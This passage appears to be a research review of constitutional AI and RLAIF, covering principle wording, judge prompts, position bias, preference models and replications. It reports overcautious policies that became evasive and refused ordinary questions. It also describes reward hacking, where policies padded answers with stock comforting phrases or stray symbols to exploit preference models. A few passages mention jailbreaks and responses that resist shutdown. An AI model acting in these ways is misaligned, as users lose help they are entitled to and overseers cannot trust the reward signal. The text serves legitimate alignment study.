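The humanity-only policy peaked at around 250 steps and then became evasive. When the researchers asked an early version to choose between immortality and limitless power, it chose immortality. At 250 steps it declined to choose and said that such questions were best left to humans. It also began many of its answers with "I am not designed to". Crowdworkers found it progressively less helpful, and its harmlessness rating eventually fell too, because they were instructed to penalise evasion.

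Kundu and colleagues think this happened mainly because the preference model had no helpfulness data. The wording of the principles fits that explanation. None of the nine humanity principles rewards a response for answering the question, so an empty refusal loses little, while three of the 16 original principles explicitly mention helpfulness. The two humanity runs also used different kinds of labels. The humanity-only run used soft labels, but in the combined run the researchers rounded the humanity labels to match the human helpfulness labels, which were hard. Rounding could have affected the result, although it is a less natural explanation for a policy that stops answering questions.

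Crowdworkers rated the humanity policy trained with helpfulness data about as helpful as the standard one and nearly as harmless, even though its preference model had no labels aimed at ordinary harmfulness. The policy also became neutral on subjects that aren't in the principles, such as whether a country should welcome immigrants, on which it declined to give a view. A developer could easily have read the nine principles without predicting this neutrality.

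A short constitution is easier to read, but it leaves more to the judge's interpretation. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem". What the judge treats as good for humanity depends in some complex way on its pretraining data and is likely to vary by language and era. They conclude that general principles can reduce the need for a long list, while specific ones still give finer control over particular harms.

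### Which wordings match people's choices?

Training a policy for every possible wording would be expensive. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested principles before training by checking whether they led a judge to make the same choices as people. The researchers collected 495 statements from earlier constitutions, public suggestions and psychological theories, narrowed them to 185, and had a language model rewrite each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". They then had a small judge, Llama-3-8B, apply each principle to 1,800 conversations from five datasets of human preferences, which produced 333,000 choices.

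On average, the judge agreed with people 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement ranged from 51.1% with the worst principle to 62.5% with the best, so wording made a modest difference. On conversations about helpfulness, agreement reached 68.5% with one of the vaguest instructions, which simply asked for the better answer.

Positively worded principles, which describe what a response should contain, matched human choices more often than negative ones, which describe what it should avoid. The odds ratio was 1.27, meaning the odds of a match were 27% higher. The paper calls this a 27% higher likelihood, but the increase in probability is smaller. If a negative principle matched human choices 55% of the time, an otherwise similar positive one would match them about 61% of the time. Principles about actions matched human choices about one percentage point more often than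 principles about character traits. The researchers sorted existing principles into these groups instead of writing each one both ways, so part of the effect may come from what the principles are about.

Kyrychenko and colleagues also looked for redundant principles. If two principles almost always lead the judge to the same choice, a constitution may not need both. They used the correlations between principles to cut a 58-principle Anthropic constitution to 15, then fine-tuned a small model on 11,230 conversations with each version. Their method trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning.

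| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resisting misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter list did clearly better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and about as well on the other tests. When developers draw principles at random, a duplicated idea counts twice, so removing near-duplicates both shortens the constitution and reduces that idea's weight. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

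The trained models followed some principles better than others. Kyrychenko and colleagues had another copy of Llama-3-8B compare each model's answers with the untrained baseline's, one principle at a time. With the 58-principle constitution, the trained model won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but only 25% on putting humanity first, and it averaged 45.5% over all the principles. It did best on specific, negatively worded principles, the reverse of the pattern in the test against human choices. So wording that helps a judge agree with people may not be the wording that most changes a policy. This result comes from one small judge and a simplified training method, so it may not hold for the full constitutional AI procedure.

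### Recovering principles from the labels

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) derive a constitution from labelled comparisons. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes principles that might explain each choice. The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests how well the remaining principles predict the original labels. It discards principles that rarely apply or predict badly, and the best of those left form the constitution.

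In one experiment, researchers reversed human preferences so that a judge could not succeed by relying on its default preferences. They extracted a constitution from 65 reversed comparisons and tested it on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the constitution and 66% with it. In a repeat with 324 comparisons in each half, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. Written principles can therefore override a capable judge's defaults, but a weaker judge may fail to apply them.

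The method can also expose preferences that nobody would write into a constitution. Findeis and colleagues tested possible biases on about 13,000 human comparisons from three datasets. A principle favouring overly lengthy responses predicted people's choices 52% to 58% of the time. One favouring numbered lists predicted them 62% to 73% of the time when it applied. Developers could run the same check on AI labels to see whether the judge rewarded something other than the principles they gave it.

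The testing step also suggests a way to consult several principles about each pair with less computation. The judge reads the pair and a group of principles together, then reports whether each principle favours the first response, favours the second or isn't relevant. This would record disagreements between principles, which are lost when a single principle is drawn at random. The judge's early answers may influence its later ones, although Findeis and colleagues found the results reliable enough for their purposes.

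Several different recovered constitutions may predict the labels equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove why the annotators chose as they did. Two constitutions could even agree on every past comparison and disagree on a new one. Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that courts face a similar difficulty. Past cases can support more than one rule, and a judge in a new case has to choose between them by appealing to considerations such as justice or policy.

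### Asking the public

Bai and colleagues wrote that a wider group of stakeholders should redevelop their principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a version of this with about 1,000 American adults, a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to vote on existing rules for a chatbot or add their own.

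The public's statements had to be turned into a constitution before training, and four of the researchers did this work (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Kyrychenko and colleagues write that the team used the votes to select statements, grouped them by hand and rewrote them as principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the participants agreed with the company's constitution in some areas and had different preferences in others. The team then trained a model on the public constitution.

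Public input changes who proposes the rules, but researchers still decide how to merge and phrase them. Kyrychenko and colleagues left the finished public constitution out of their tests because researchers had modified the original statements. They instead used the 20 statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. If a team merges ten popular statements into one principle, that principle is as likely to be drawn at random as one based on a single statement, unless the team adjusts the odds.

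## Which choices about the judge and the response pairs affect label quality?

After writing the principles, developers still have to choose a judge, write the rest of its prompt, pick a model to generate the two responses, and decide which response the judge reads first. Lee and colleagues tested several of these choices with Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023. Judges have become much more capable since then, so the percentages they reported are out of date, but their comparisons between set-ups are still useful because a newer judge could have the same problems.

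### Measuring agreement with people

The usual measure of label quality is how often the judge picks the response that a person picked. Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to a winner and compared that winner with the human choice on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks. One task was summarising Reddit posts. The other two used Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

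Mistakes in the human labels limit how high the agreement can go. Suppose the judge picks the better response 90% of the time, the human label is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

So 70% agreement can come from a judge that is much more accurate than the people it is compared with.

The best PaLM 2 judge agreed with people on 78.0% of the summary pairs. Human annotators agree with one another on 73% to 77% of the dataset's pairs, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the judge does well in absolute terms. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because they tested it only on pairs for which the human annotator had been highly confident, and those are probably easier.

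### Judge size

Before using language models as judges, Bai and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise the better of two responses. Anthropic's researchers had already written 221 test pairs for an earlier paper, but newer models got well over 90% of them right, so Bai and colleagues added 217 harder pairs, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness. In some of these, an evasive reply should lose to one that is both harmless and helpful.

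"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" compared language models answering a multiple-choice question with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, using a combined set of 438 response pairs. The language models improved with size, and the larger ones did significantly better when they reasoned before answering. From this trend, the researchers expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to be competitive with the preference models. Kundu and colleagues trained a preference model on labels from a 175-billion-parameter judge that applied a broad principle about the good of humanity. Consistent with that forecast, their model beat one trained on human labels at judging harmfulness.

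Lee and colleagues tested the effect of judge size by having three sizes of PaLM 2 compare the same pairs of summaries. The large version chose the same summary as people 78.0% of the time, the small one 73.8% and the extra-small one 62.7%. A larger judge needs extra compute only once, because the labeling is finished before reinforcement learning begins.

The more recent experiments with reversed preferences also point to capability, since GPT-4o could follow the recovered constitutions and GPT-3.5-Turbo could not.

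### Worked examples and reasoning

Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt. Their basic prompt asked which response was better or, for the harmlessness task, which was more harmful. The detailed prompt gave longer instructions like those for human annotators. For summaries, it defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, so it included a small rubric within a pairwise comparison. They tried each prompt with and without worked examples and reasoning. The table shows how often the large judge agreed with people.

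| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no examples | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, one example | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Basic, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Basic with reasoning, no examples | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, no examples | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, one example | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
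| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Detailed with reasoning, no examples | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed with reasoning, one example | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed with reasoning, two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Most of these differences are small. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so a half-point gap between two prompts could be noise. The best prompt beat the basic one by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness.

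Worked examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the prompt cut agreement by 7.6 points, even though the whole prompt fitted within the judge's input limit. To check whether the choice of example was to blame, the researchers repeated the one-example test ten times with different examples. The best result only matched the one with no example. They suggest that the judge could already do the task without examples, so adding them may have been a distraction.

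Harmlessness is the most important task for constitutional AI, because people still label the helpfulness comparisons. The best prompt for it had two worked examples and no reasoning, which is close to the main design in the constitutional AI paper. Bai and colleagues found that worked examples and reasoning both significantly improved models' accuracy at identifying harmful behaviour. They tested this on 254 conversations to which two people had each given the highest or lowest possible harmfulness score. Such extreme cases are easier than most of the pairs a judge has to label.

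The two papers report somewhat different effects of reasoning. It helped the larger models on the 438-pair test, but in the PaLM 2 experiments it raised agreement on harmlessness by only 1.2 points with the basic prompt and not at all with the detailed one. When the detailed prompt already had two examples, adding reasoning lowered agreement by 2.4 points. One possible explanation is that the 438-pair test contained many subtle cases written by researchers, where thinking through the options would help, while the crowdworkers' labels were too noisy for reasoning to improve agreement. The experiments also used different models, and neither paper tests this explanation.

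Reasoning can also introduce mistakes. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a summary mentions a girlfriend's "lack of college graduation", and the judge marks it down for claiming that she has graduated. The judge picks the other summary, which may well be better, but for a false reason. Developers who want to use written reasoning to audit labels therefore have to check the reasoning as well as the verdict.

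### Averaging several lines of reasoning

A judge that writes out its reasoning may reach different verdicts on different attempts. Averaging over several attempts ought to cancel some of the random errors. Bai and colleagues reported a small gain in accuracy from averaging five samples, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging made their judge worse:

| Samples | Temperature | Agreement on summaries |
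|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0 it always picks the most likely next word, so sampling again would produce the same reasoning. The researchers had to raise the temperature to get 16 different lines of reasoning, so the first row differs from the others in both temperature and number of samples.

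The randomness in the judge's sampling seems to have lowered agreement. Agreement fell steadily as the temperature rose, while using four samples instead of 16 changed the results by no more than 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues likewise suspect that a higher temperature produces worse reasoning. At a temperature of 1.0, for instance, the judge praised a summary for mentioning that some kittens had the parasite Giardia, a detail that appeared only in the other summary.

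The missing test is of a single sample at a temperature of 1.0. If it agreed with people less than 72.8% of the time, averaging would be helping, but not enough to make up for the worse reasoning at that temperature. The two papers' results would then be compatible, because averaging five random samples could beat one random sample and still lose to one sample taken at a lower temperature. The gain on Anthropic's test may also be partly luck, since two points on 438 pairs is only about nine pairs.

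Averaging can also recover the uncertainty that is hidden when the judge reasons. Based on the PaLM 2 figures, developers who average for this reason would get more graded labels, but agreement would fall by roughly two to five points.

### The order of the two responses

A judge may favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested for this position bias by showing the judge each pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge that considers only the content should pick the same summary both times, so picking the same position both times is a sign of bias.

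| PaLM 2 judge | Same position both times | Position it usually favoured in those cases | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | First (94%) | 78.0% |
| Small | 21% | Second (91%) | 73.8% |
| Extra-small | 56% | Second (99%) | 62.7% |

The large judge tended to favor the response shown first and the smaller ones the response shown second, so developers cannot assume which position a judge will favor and correct for it in advance.

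Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias may be one reason why smaller judges agree less with people. A rough calculation supports this. If a judge's final label is no better than a coin flip when it sticks to one position, the extra-small judge would be right on 28 of those 56 pairs in every 100. To reach 62.7% overall, it would have to be right on about 79% of the other 44. The same calculation gives 80% for the small judge and 84% for the large one, so most of the 11-point difference between the two smaller judges would come from position bias. The coin-flip assumption is probably too harsh, because the final label still carries some information about the content, so position bias may explain less of the difference than this estimate suggests.

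The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders and average the two probabilities. Take a new pair of responses to the wifi prompt, and suppose the judge gives response B a probability of 0.80 in one order and 0.55 in the other. The label is:

(0.80 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.675

This label corresponds to a score gap of 0.73. A single run would have given a gap of either 1.39 or 0.20, depending on the order.

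Averaging the two probabilities works less well when position bias is strong. Suppose B gets 0.98 in one order and 0.10 in the other. The average is 0.54, which is close to no preference. But if position adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds in one order and subtracts the same amount in the other, the judge's underlying preference for B is about 0.70, which averaging the log-odds would recover. In the milder example, averaging log-odds gives 0.69 and averaging probabilities gives 0.675, so the choice makes little difference.

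Swapping the order of the responses is also useful with a judge that reasons before choosing. Once its probabilities are clamped to 40–60%, nearly all of its labels are 0.40 or 0.60. If swapping reverses the judge's preference, the two labels average to 0.50, which favors neither response.

The constitutional AI paper doesn't mention swapping the order of the responses. Bai and colleagues wrote six worked examples for the reasoning judge, and B is the right answer in four of them, which might have biased the judge toward B. But position bias probably did limited harm to their preference model, which isn't given each response's position in the judge's prompt. Both responses also came from the same model, so neither position should have held better responses on average. Under those conditions, position bias adds noise and weakens the labels, but it doesn't consistently favor any particular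 kind of response. It would favor one model's responses if developers compared two different models and always put the same one first.

A preference model can average out some of this noise. When Lee and colleagues trained one on the extra-small judge's labels, it agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 62.7% for the judge itself. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so the comparison only suggests an improvement.

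Running the judge twice, once in each order, doubles the cost of labelling, but an AI label still costs far less than a human one. Position bias was much lower in the larger PaLM 2 models, which is a reason to expect less of it in today's stronger judges. Even so, swapping the order changed the large version's preference on nearly a fifth of the pairs. Developers can measure the rate for their own judge by swapping the order on a few hundred pairs.

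### Which model writes the responses?

Bai and colleagues suspected that using SL-CAI to generate the response pairs would lead to better results because the pairs would match the policy's early output, but they report no comparison with another generator.

As the policy changes, the preference model has to score responses that look less and less like its training data, so it becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". Developers can sample new pairs from the current policy, have the judge label them, and update the preference model. Anthropic had found such updates valuable with human labels, and Bai and colleagues point out that AI labels would let developers automate the whole process.

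In their work on traits such as a stated desire for power, Kundu and colleagues tested how the model that writes the responses affects the preference model. They trained three preference models with 175 billion parameters, using the same questions, principles and judge, and changed only the response generator, which had 6.4 billion, 22 billion or 175 billion parameters. The preference model trained on the smallest generator's responses was consistently best at scoring harmless answers above risky ones. Preference models trained on the largest generator's responses never did particularly well, whatever their own size.

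The researchers tentatively attribute this to the diversity of the answers. Two answers from a small model may differ in meaning, with one accepting a shutdown, for example, and the other resisting it, while two from a large model may make the same point in different words. The judge still has to favour one, so it may decide on structure or phrasing, and the preference model then learns patterns unrelated to the trait. The researchers had already used generators only a third of the way through their helpfulness training, because these give more varied answers than fully trained ones.

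Similar responses would also make position bias more harmful. In the milder example above, position shifts the log-odds by about 0.59 in either direction, while the content favours B by about 0.79, so B wins in both orders. If the responses were nearly the same and the content favoured B by only 0.10, B's probability of winning would be 0.67 in one order and 0.38 in the other, so the order would decide the winner.

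Kundu and colleagues tried to make the 175-billion-parameter generator's responses more diverse by changing its temperature, but this made a negligible difference to the preference models. They think a higher temperature mostly varies the wording, not the ideas. The result fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, and they call the question open. A small model may also make more obvious mistakes, which would make its responses easier to judge.

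These results don't settle whether developers should use a matched generator or a more varied one. The tests for the trait models used questions with prewritten answers, many of them a plain yes or no, so they didn't measure how well a preference model scores a policy's long responses. A close match isn't essential, since the 175-billion-parameter policy trained on humanity and helpfulness labels did well with a preference model built partly on the small generator's responses. But Kundu and colleagues didn't train a second policy on pairs from the large generator, which would show whether variety makes up for the mismatch.

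### Accurate preference models and good policies

Developers expect better labels to produce a better policy. Lee and colleagues tested this by training two summarisation policies that differed only in the labelling prompt. The judge with the basic prompt, without examples or reasoning, agreed with people 76.1% of the time, while the judge with the detailed prompt and reasoning agreed 78.0% of the time.

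People preferred the second policy's summaries in 59% of direct comparisons, a large effect for a 1.9-point difference in agreement. Part of the effect came from length, and the figure fell to 55% after a statistical correction that estimates the result for summaries of equal length.

The researchers tested each preference model on held-out human comparisons by checking whether it gave the preferred summary the higher score. The model trained on the basic prompt's labels was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the detailed prompt's labels. Choosing the model with the higher held-out accuracy would therefore have led to the worse policy.

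Held-out accuracy also predicted policy quality poorly when the labels came from people. Preference models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks, by 2.4 to 8.2 points, but the resulting policies were no better. The accuracy test favoured the models trained on human labels because people had labelled the test data too.

Accuracy also measures only whether the better response scores higher, not by how much, even though the size of the gap affects how strongly reinforcement learning pushes the policy. The test covers only responses that somebody has already compared. A preference model might overrate a habit that is rare in those responses and still do well on the test, while a policy trained on its scores could learn to repeat the habit constantly.

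Two policies are too few to show how often this reversal happens, and Lee and colleagues call for more rigorous experiments. They advise judging a preference model by training a policy on it and having people evaluate the policy's responses.

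## How do models trained on AI comparisons behave?

Bai and colleagues tested their models by collecting 10,274 crowdworker comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The comparisons covered 24 snapshots, which are copies of the models saved at different points in training. On average, each snapshot appeared in about 860 helpfulness and 680 harmlessness comparisons.

RL-CAI, the policy from the reinforcement-learning stage, was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI, its starting point. It was also more harmless than two policies trained by RLHF, one on helpfulness labels alone and one on helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Training with a judge that reasoned before choosing made RL-CAI slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The researchers describe RL-CAI as "virtually never evasive".

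The loss in helpfulness was small. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a newsletter article about the paper, gives approximate helpfulness ratings of 110 for the constitutional policy, 100 for the RLHF policy trained on both kinds of label, and 145 for the one trained only on helpfulness. A 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51%, which is too close to a tie to be strong evidence of a difference with this number of comparisons. The constitutional policy would win about 45% of the time against the helpfulness-only policy.

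The comparison with SL-CAI is good evidence that the second stage improves the model, because RL-CAI started as SL-CAI and the same pool of workers judged both under the same instructions. Besides the AI labels, the second stage added human helpfulness labels and nearly a million extra prompts. But training on helpfulness labels alone tends to make a model more harmful, so the AI labels are the most likely cause of the gain in harmlessness.

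### Why the RLHF comparison is confounded

The two kinds of policy in these tests differed in more than the source of their labels, so the tests don't show that AI labels teach harmlessness better than human labels do. Caputo writes that models trained with constitutional AI and similar methods are more harmless than models trained with RLHF alone. That may be true of the finished models, but the difference may not come from the labels.

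| | RLHF on both kinds of label | RL-CAI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harmlessness labels | Crowdworkers | Judge model |
| Instruction behind those labels | Pick the more harmful response | Apply one of 16 principles |
| Starting model | Pretrained model | SL-CAI |
| Instruction in the final test | Prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones | Prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones |

The biggest problem is that the workers' instructions changed. The human harmlessness labels come from the earlier RLHF project, in which workers considered only harm and often favored evasive answers. In the final tests, the researchers told workers to choose the more nuanced and transparent response when two were similarly harmless.

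In the wifi example, one refusal, response A, says only "I can't help with that", while the other, response B, explains the objection and suggests asking for a guest password. A worker looking for the more harmful response has little reason to choose either, and might pick B because it says more. The final test's instructions clearly favor B. A policy could therefore learn perfectly from the earlier labels and still do poorly on the final test.

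Bai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report two results that fit it. The harmlessness rating of the policy trained on both kinds of human label fell late in training, and they suspect the policy was becoming more evasive. The gap in harmlessness between the two RLHF policies was also much smaller than in their earlier paper. They think the new instructions raised the rating of the helpfulness-only policy, which seldom evades, and lowered the other's. They had also changed their pool of workers, from mainly Upwork and MTurk to Surge AI for the final tests.

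RL-CAI started reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the RLHF policies started from pretrained models. Part of RL-CAI's lead could therefore come from the supervised stage, and an RLHF run that started from SL-CAI might have closed some of the gap.

Another test in the paper avoids the penalty for evasion, because it should score a flat refusal as harmless. In earlier red-teaming work, crowdworkers had rated from 0 to 4 how far they had succeeded in getting a model to say something harmful. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict these ratings and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. During training, the helpfulness-only policy became more harmful, while RL-CAI and the policy trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels from humans became less harmful. The human harmlessness labels were therefore teaching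 harmlessness, even while the rating of the policy trained on them was falling in the comparison tests. The researchers warn that the scores may be poorly calibrated, since workers used the scale differently.

To isolate the effect of AI labels, the researchers would have needed people to label the same SL-CAI response pairs under the new instructions. They could then have trained two policies from SL-CAI, one on the human labels and one on the AI labels.

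### Comparing AI and human labels directly

Lee and colleagues came much closer to this design. They point out that the constitutional AI paper never directly compared AI and human feedback, so they took pairs of responses that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 label them again. They trained one preference model on each set of labels, then used the same reinforcement-learning method to train a policy against each model. Both policies started from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as the baseline.

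People ranked the policies' summaries and helpful answers, with no ties allowed. For harmlessness, the researchers found many responses equally safe and hard to rank, so raters marked each one separately as harmful or harmless. Three people rated every example. The researchers also corrected the results for length, because the trained policies tended to write longer responses.

| Result | As rated | Corrected for length |
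|---|---|---|
| **Summaries** | | |
| AI labels beat baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels beat baseline | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| **Helpful dialogue** | | |
| AI labels beat baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels beat baseline | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| **Harmless responses** | | |
| Baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Human labels | 76% | 78% |
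| AI labels | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, the two kinds of label worked about equally well, with no statistically significant differences before correcting for length. On summaries, length accounted for more than half of each trained policy's advantage over the baseline. The trained policies' summaries averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. The corrected figures are estimates because they depend on a simple statistical model of how length affects people's choices.

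12% of the AI-label policy's responses were harmful, half the rate of the human-label policy. Evasiveness can't explain this difference in the same way it might explain Anthropic's result, because these raters weren't told to penalise evasive responses.

However, the human labels came from the same Anthropic dataset, where annotators made noisy choices between responses that were often equally safe. The result shows only that PaLM 2's labels worked better than those particular human labels. Better instructions or more careful annotators might have produced a different result. The harmless rate also doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy that refused every request could score 100%.

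The experiment didn't use a constitution either. The judge received one fixed prompt for each task, so the results support using AI labels in general but don't test drawing principles at random.

Lee and colleagues trained another summarisation policy on labels from a much weaker judge, and it did surprisingly well. The judge, the extra-small PaLM 2, was the same size as the policy and agreed with people far less often than the large model did. People preferred the new policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large model's labels. After correction for length, both figures were 59%.

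Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A summarisation policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone in the same test, and the difference wasn't significant. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after correction for length.

The researchers noticed that the human-label policy sometimes invented details in its summaries, such as an author's age, where the AI-label policy did not. The AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Neither pattern is well established, because a blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

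Developers still use human labels despite findings like these. In his textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert writes that AI-generated preference data performs comparably to human data in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Harsh replies and stock phrases

Bai and colleagues found that too much training made RL-CAI's answers worse. Some models responded too harshly to harmful prompts. Others added the same comforting phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers.

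In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The policy correctly says that the idea is false and harmful, then says it understands why the user might wonder, tells them "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offers to listen. Each of these sentences could suit some conversations, but the policy has learned to use them almost regardless of what the user asked.

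The design of the reward makes this kind of habit easy to learn. Suppose the judge tends to prefer the kinder of two SL-CAI responses. The preference model then learns to give kind phrases a higher score, but it scores each response separately, so it can't penalize the policy for ending a thousand answers the same way. If a kind phrase raises the score even slightly on most prompts, the policy gets more reward by adding it to every answer.

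The drift penalty barely discourages overusing a phrase. Suppose the starting model would use a phrase in one response out of 1,000, and the policy learns to use it every time without changing anything else. The KL divergence rises by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With the penalty weight λ at 0.001, as in Anthropic's runs, the penalty is 0.007 points. The phrase is therefore worth adding if it raises the score by more than 0.007, which corresponds to winning a comparison 50.2% of the time instead of 50%.

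Lee and colleagues weighted their drift penalty about 50 times as heavily. By the same calculation, a phrase would have to add about 0.36 points, which is enough to win 59% of comparisons, to be worth using everywhere. Even so, several summaries from their policy trained on AI labels ended with "How do I get over this?" when the original poster hadn't asked anything like that.

Policies trained on human labels and policies trained on AI labels both often put stray full stops or spaces at the end of their summaries, so AI labels aren't the only possible cause of such habits. Lee and colleagues suspected that the policies were exploiting the preference models, and removed the extra symbols before showing the summaries to people.

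Anthropic's researchers tried to fix the problem by changing how the labels were produced. They added warnings about tone to the principles, drew principles at random, and used soft or clamped labels. After reading samples, they thought the responses had become better and more varied.

Developers can also choose an earlier snapshot of the model. Lee and colleagues picked four high-scoring snapshots from each run, had a separate language model compare their responses with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. These checks can catch a policy whose reward is still rising while its answers get worse. The separate language model might share the original judge's preferences, so the human check is still useful.

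### Replications and direct preference optimisation

Most outside replications use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of a preference model and reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. It uses the same loss as a preference model, but replaces each response's score with β × log(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it). The constant β controls how strongly training discourages drift from the starting model.

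DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but the policy in these replications learns from a fixed set of responses, so they don't test what happens when a policy writes new responses and is trained to raise a preference model's scores. RL-CAI probably developed its stock phrases through that kind of training.

*Constitution or Collapse* (Zhang, 2025) closely followed the original labelling format. Zhang first used supervised training on about 10,000 rewritten answers to fine-tune a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model then wrote two responses to each red-teaming prompt, and GPT-4o chose between them according to one of Anthropic's principles. Zhang discarded the cases where GPT-4o could not choose, about 3%, leaving 5,000 comparisons for DPO training.

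The share of harmful prompts that succeeded against the model fell from 71% to 42%. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss came from the second turn, where the score fell by a point. But the baseline had gone through neither stage of constitutional AI, so the supervised rewrites could have produced much of the change.

The final model also repeated polite endings such as "Have a great day! :)" several times in one response. This resembles RL-CAI's stock phrases, but Zhang traces it to repeated emojis in the rewritten answers from the supervised stage. Zhang suggests cleaning the rewrites before training but leaves this to future work. Lambert writes that such failures mostly occur when a model trains on its own unfiltered, repetitive output, and that filtering and mixing in other data largely prevent them.

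Zhang suggests that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but one run with noisy data is weak evidence for that. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs*, Menke and Tan tested self-critique on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found large reductions in harm for the Llama-based models, while the others struggled to detect harm. The type of model may therefore matter as well as its size, though their study didn't test AI comparisons.

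Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) gives a recipe for training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model without an AI judge in the second stage. Each training pair contains the model's first answer to a harmful prompt and its own rewrite of that answer, and the rewrite always counts as the preferred response. The LessWrong post *contextual constitutional ai* builds its pairs the same way. These experiments test whether a model can learn from the rewrites through direct preference optimization (DPO), but they provide no evidence about a judge's choices.

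The recipe compares the two stages on ten red-teaming prompts. After the supervised stage, the model avoided harmful output on all ten, so DPO couldn't improve on that. With a jailbreak added, the model avoided it on five of the ten, both before and after DPO. DPO improved a version trained to refuse sarcastically from seven to nine out of ten under the jailbreak, but Hugging Face found the result "a bit too over-trained and snarky" and recommended the supervised version. Ten prompts can reveal only large differences, but the results are a reason not to credit the second stage with everything a finished model does well.

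### Would better examples work just as well?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned whether AI feedback is worth using when a strong model could write the training examples itself. They noticed that many popular RLAIF projects first fine-tuned a policy on answers from GPT-3.5, then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. The improvement from the feedback stage might come from the switch to a better model.

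One experiment compared two ways of training open models to follow ordinary instructions. One version of each model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then from GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the rest, using direct preference optimization (DPO). The other learned to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 also judged the final test, which should have favoured the version trained on its comparisons.

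AI feedback usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well as AI feedback or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the initial answers and the comparisons, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was similar when Claude was the stronger model.

The paper's explanation is that comparisons can reward only answers that appear in the data. In a simplified simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's typical answer ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training the student on comparisons between its own answers improved it, but training it to copy the teacher improved it more, because the student almost never produced an answer as good as the teacher's.

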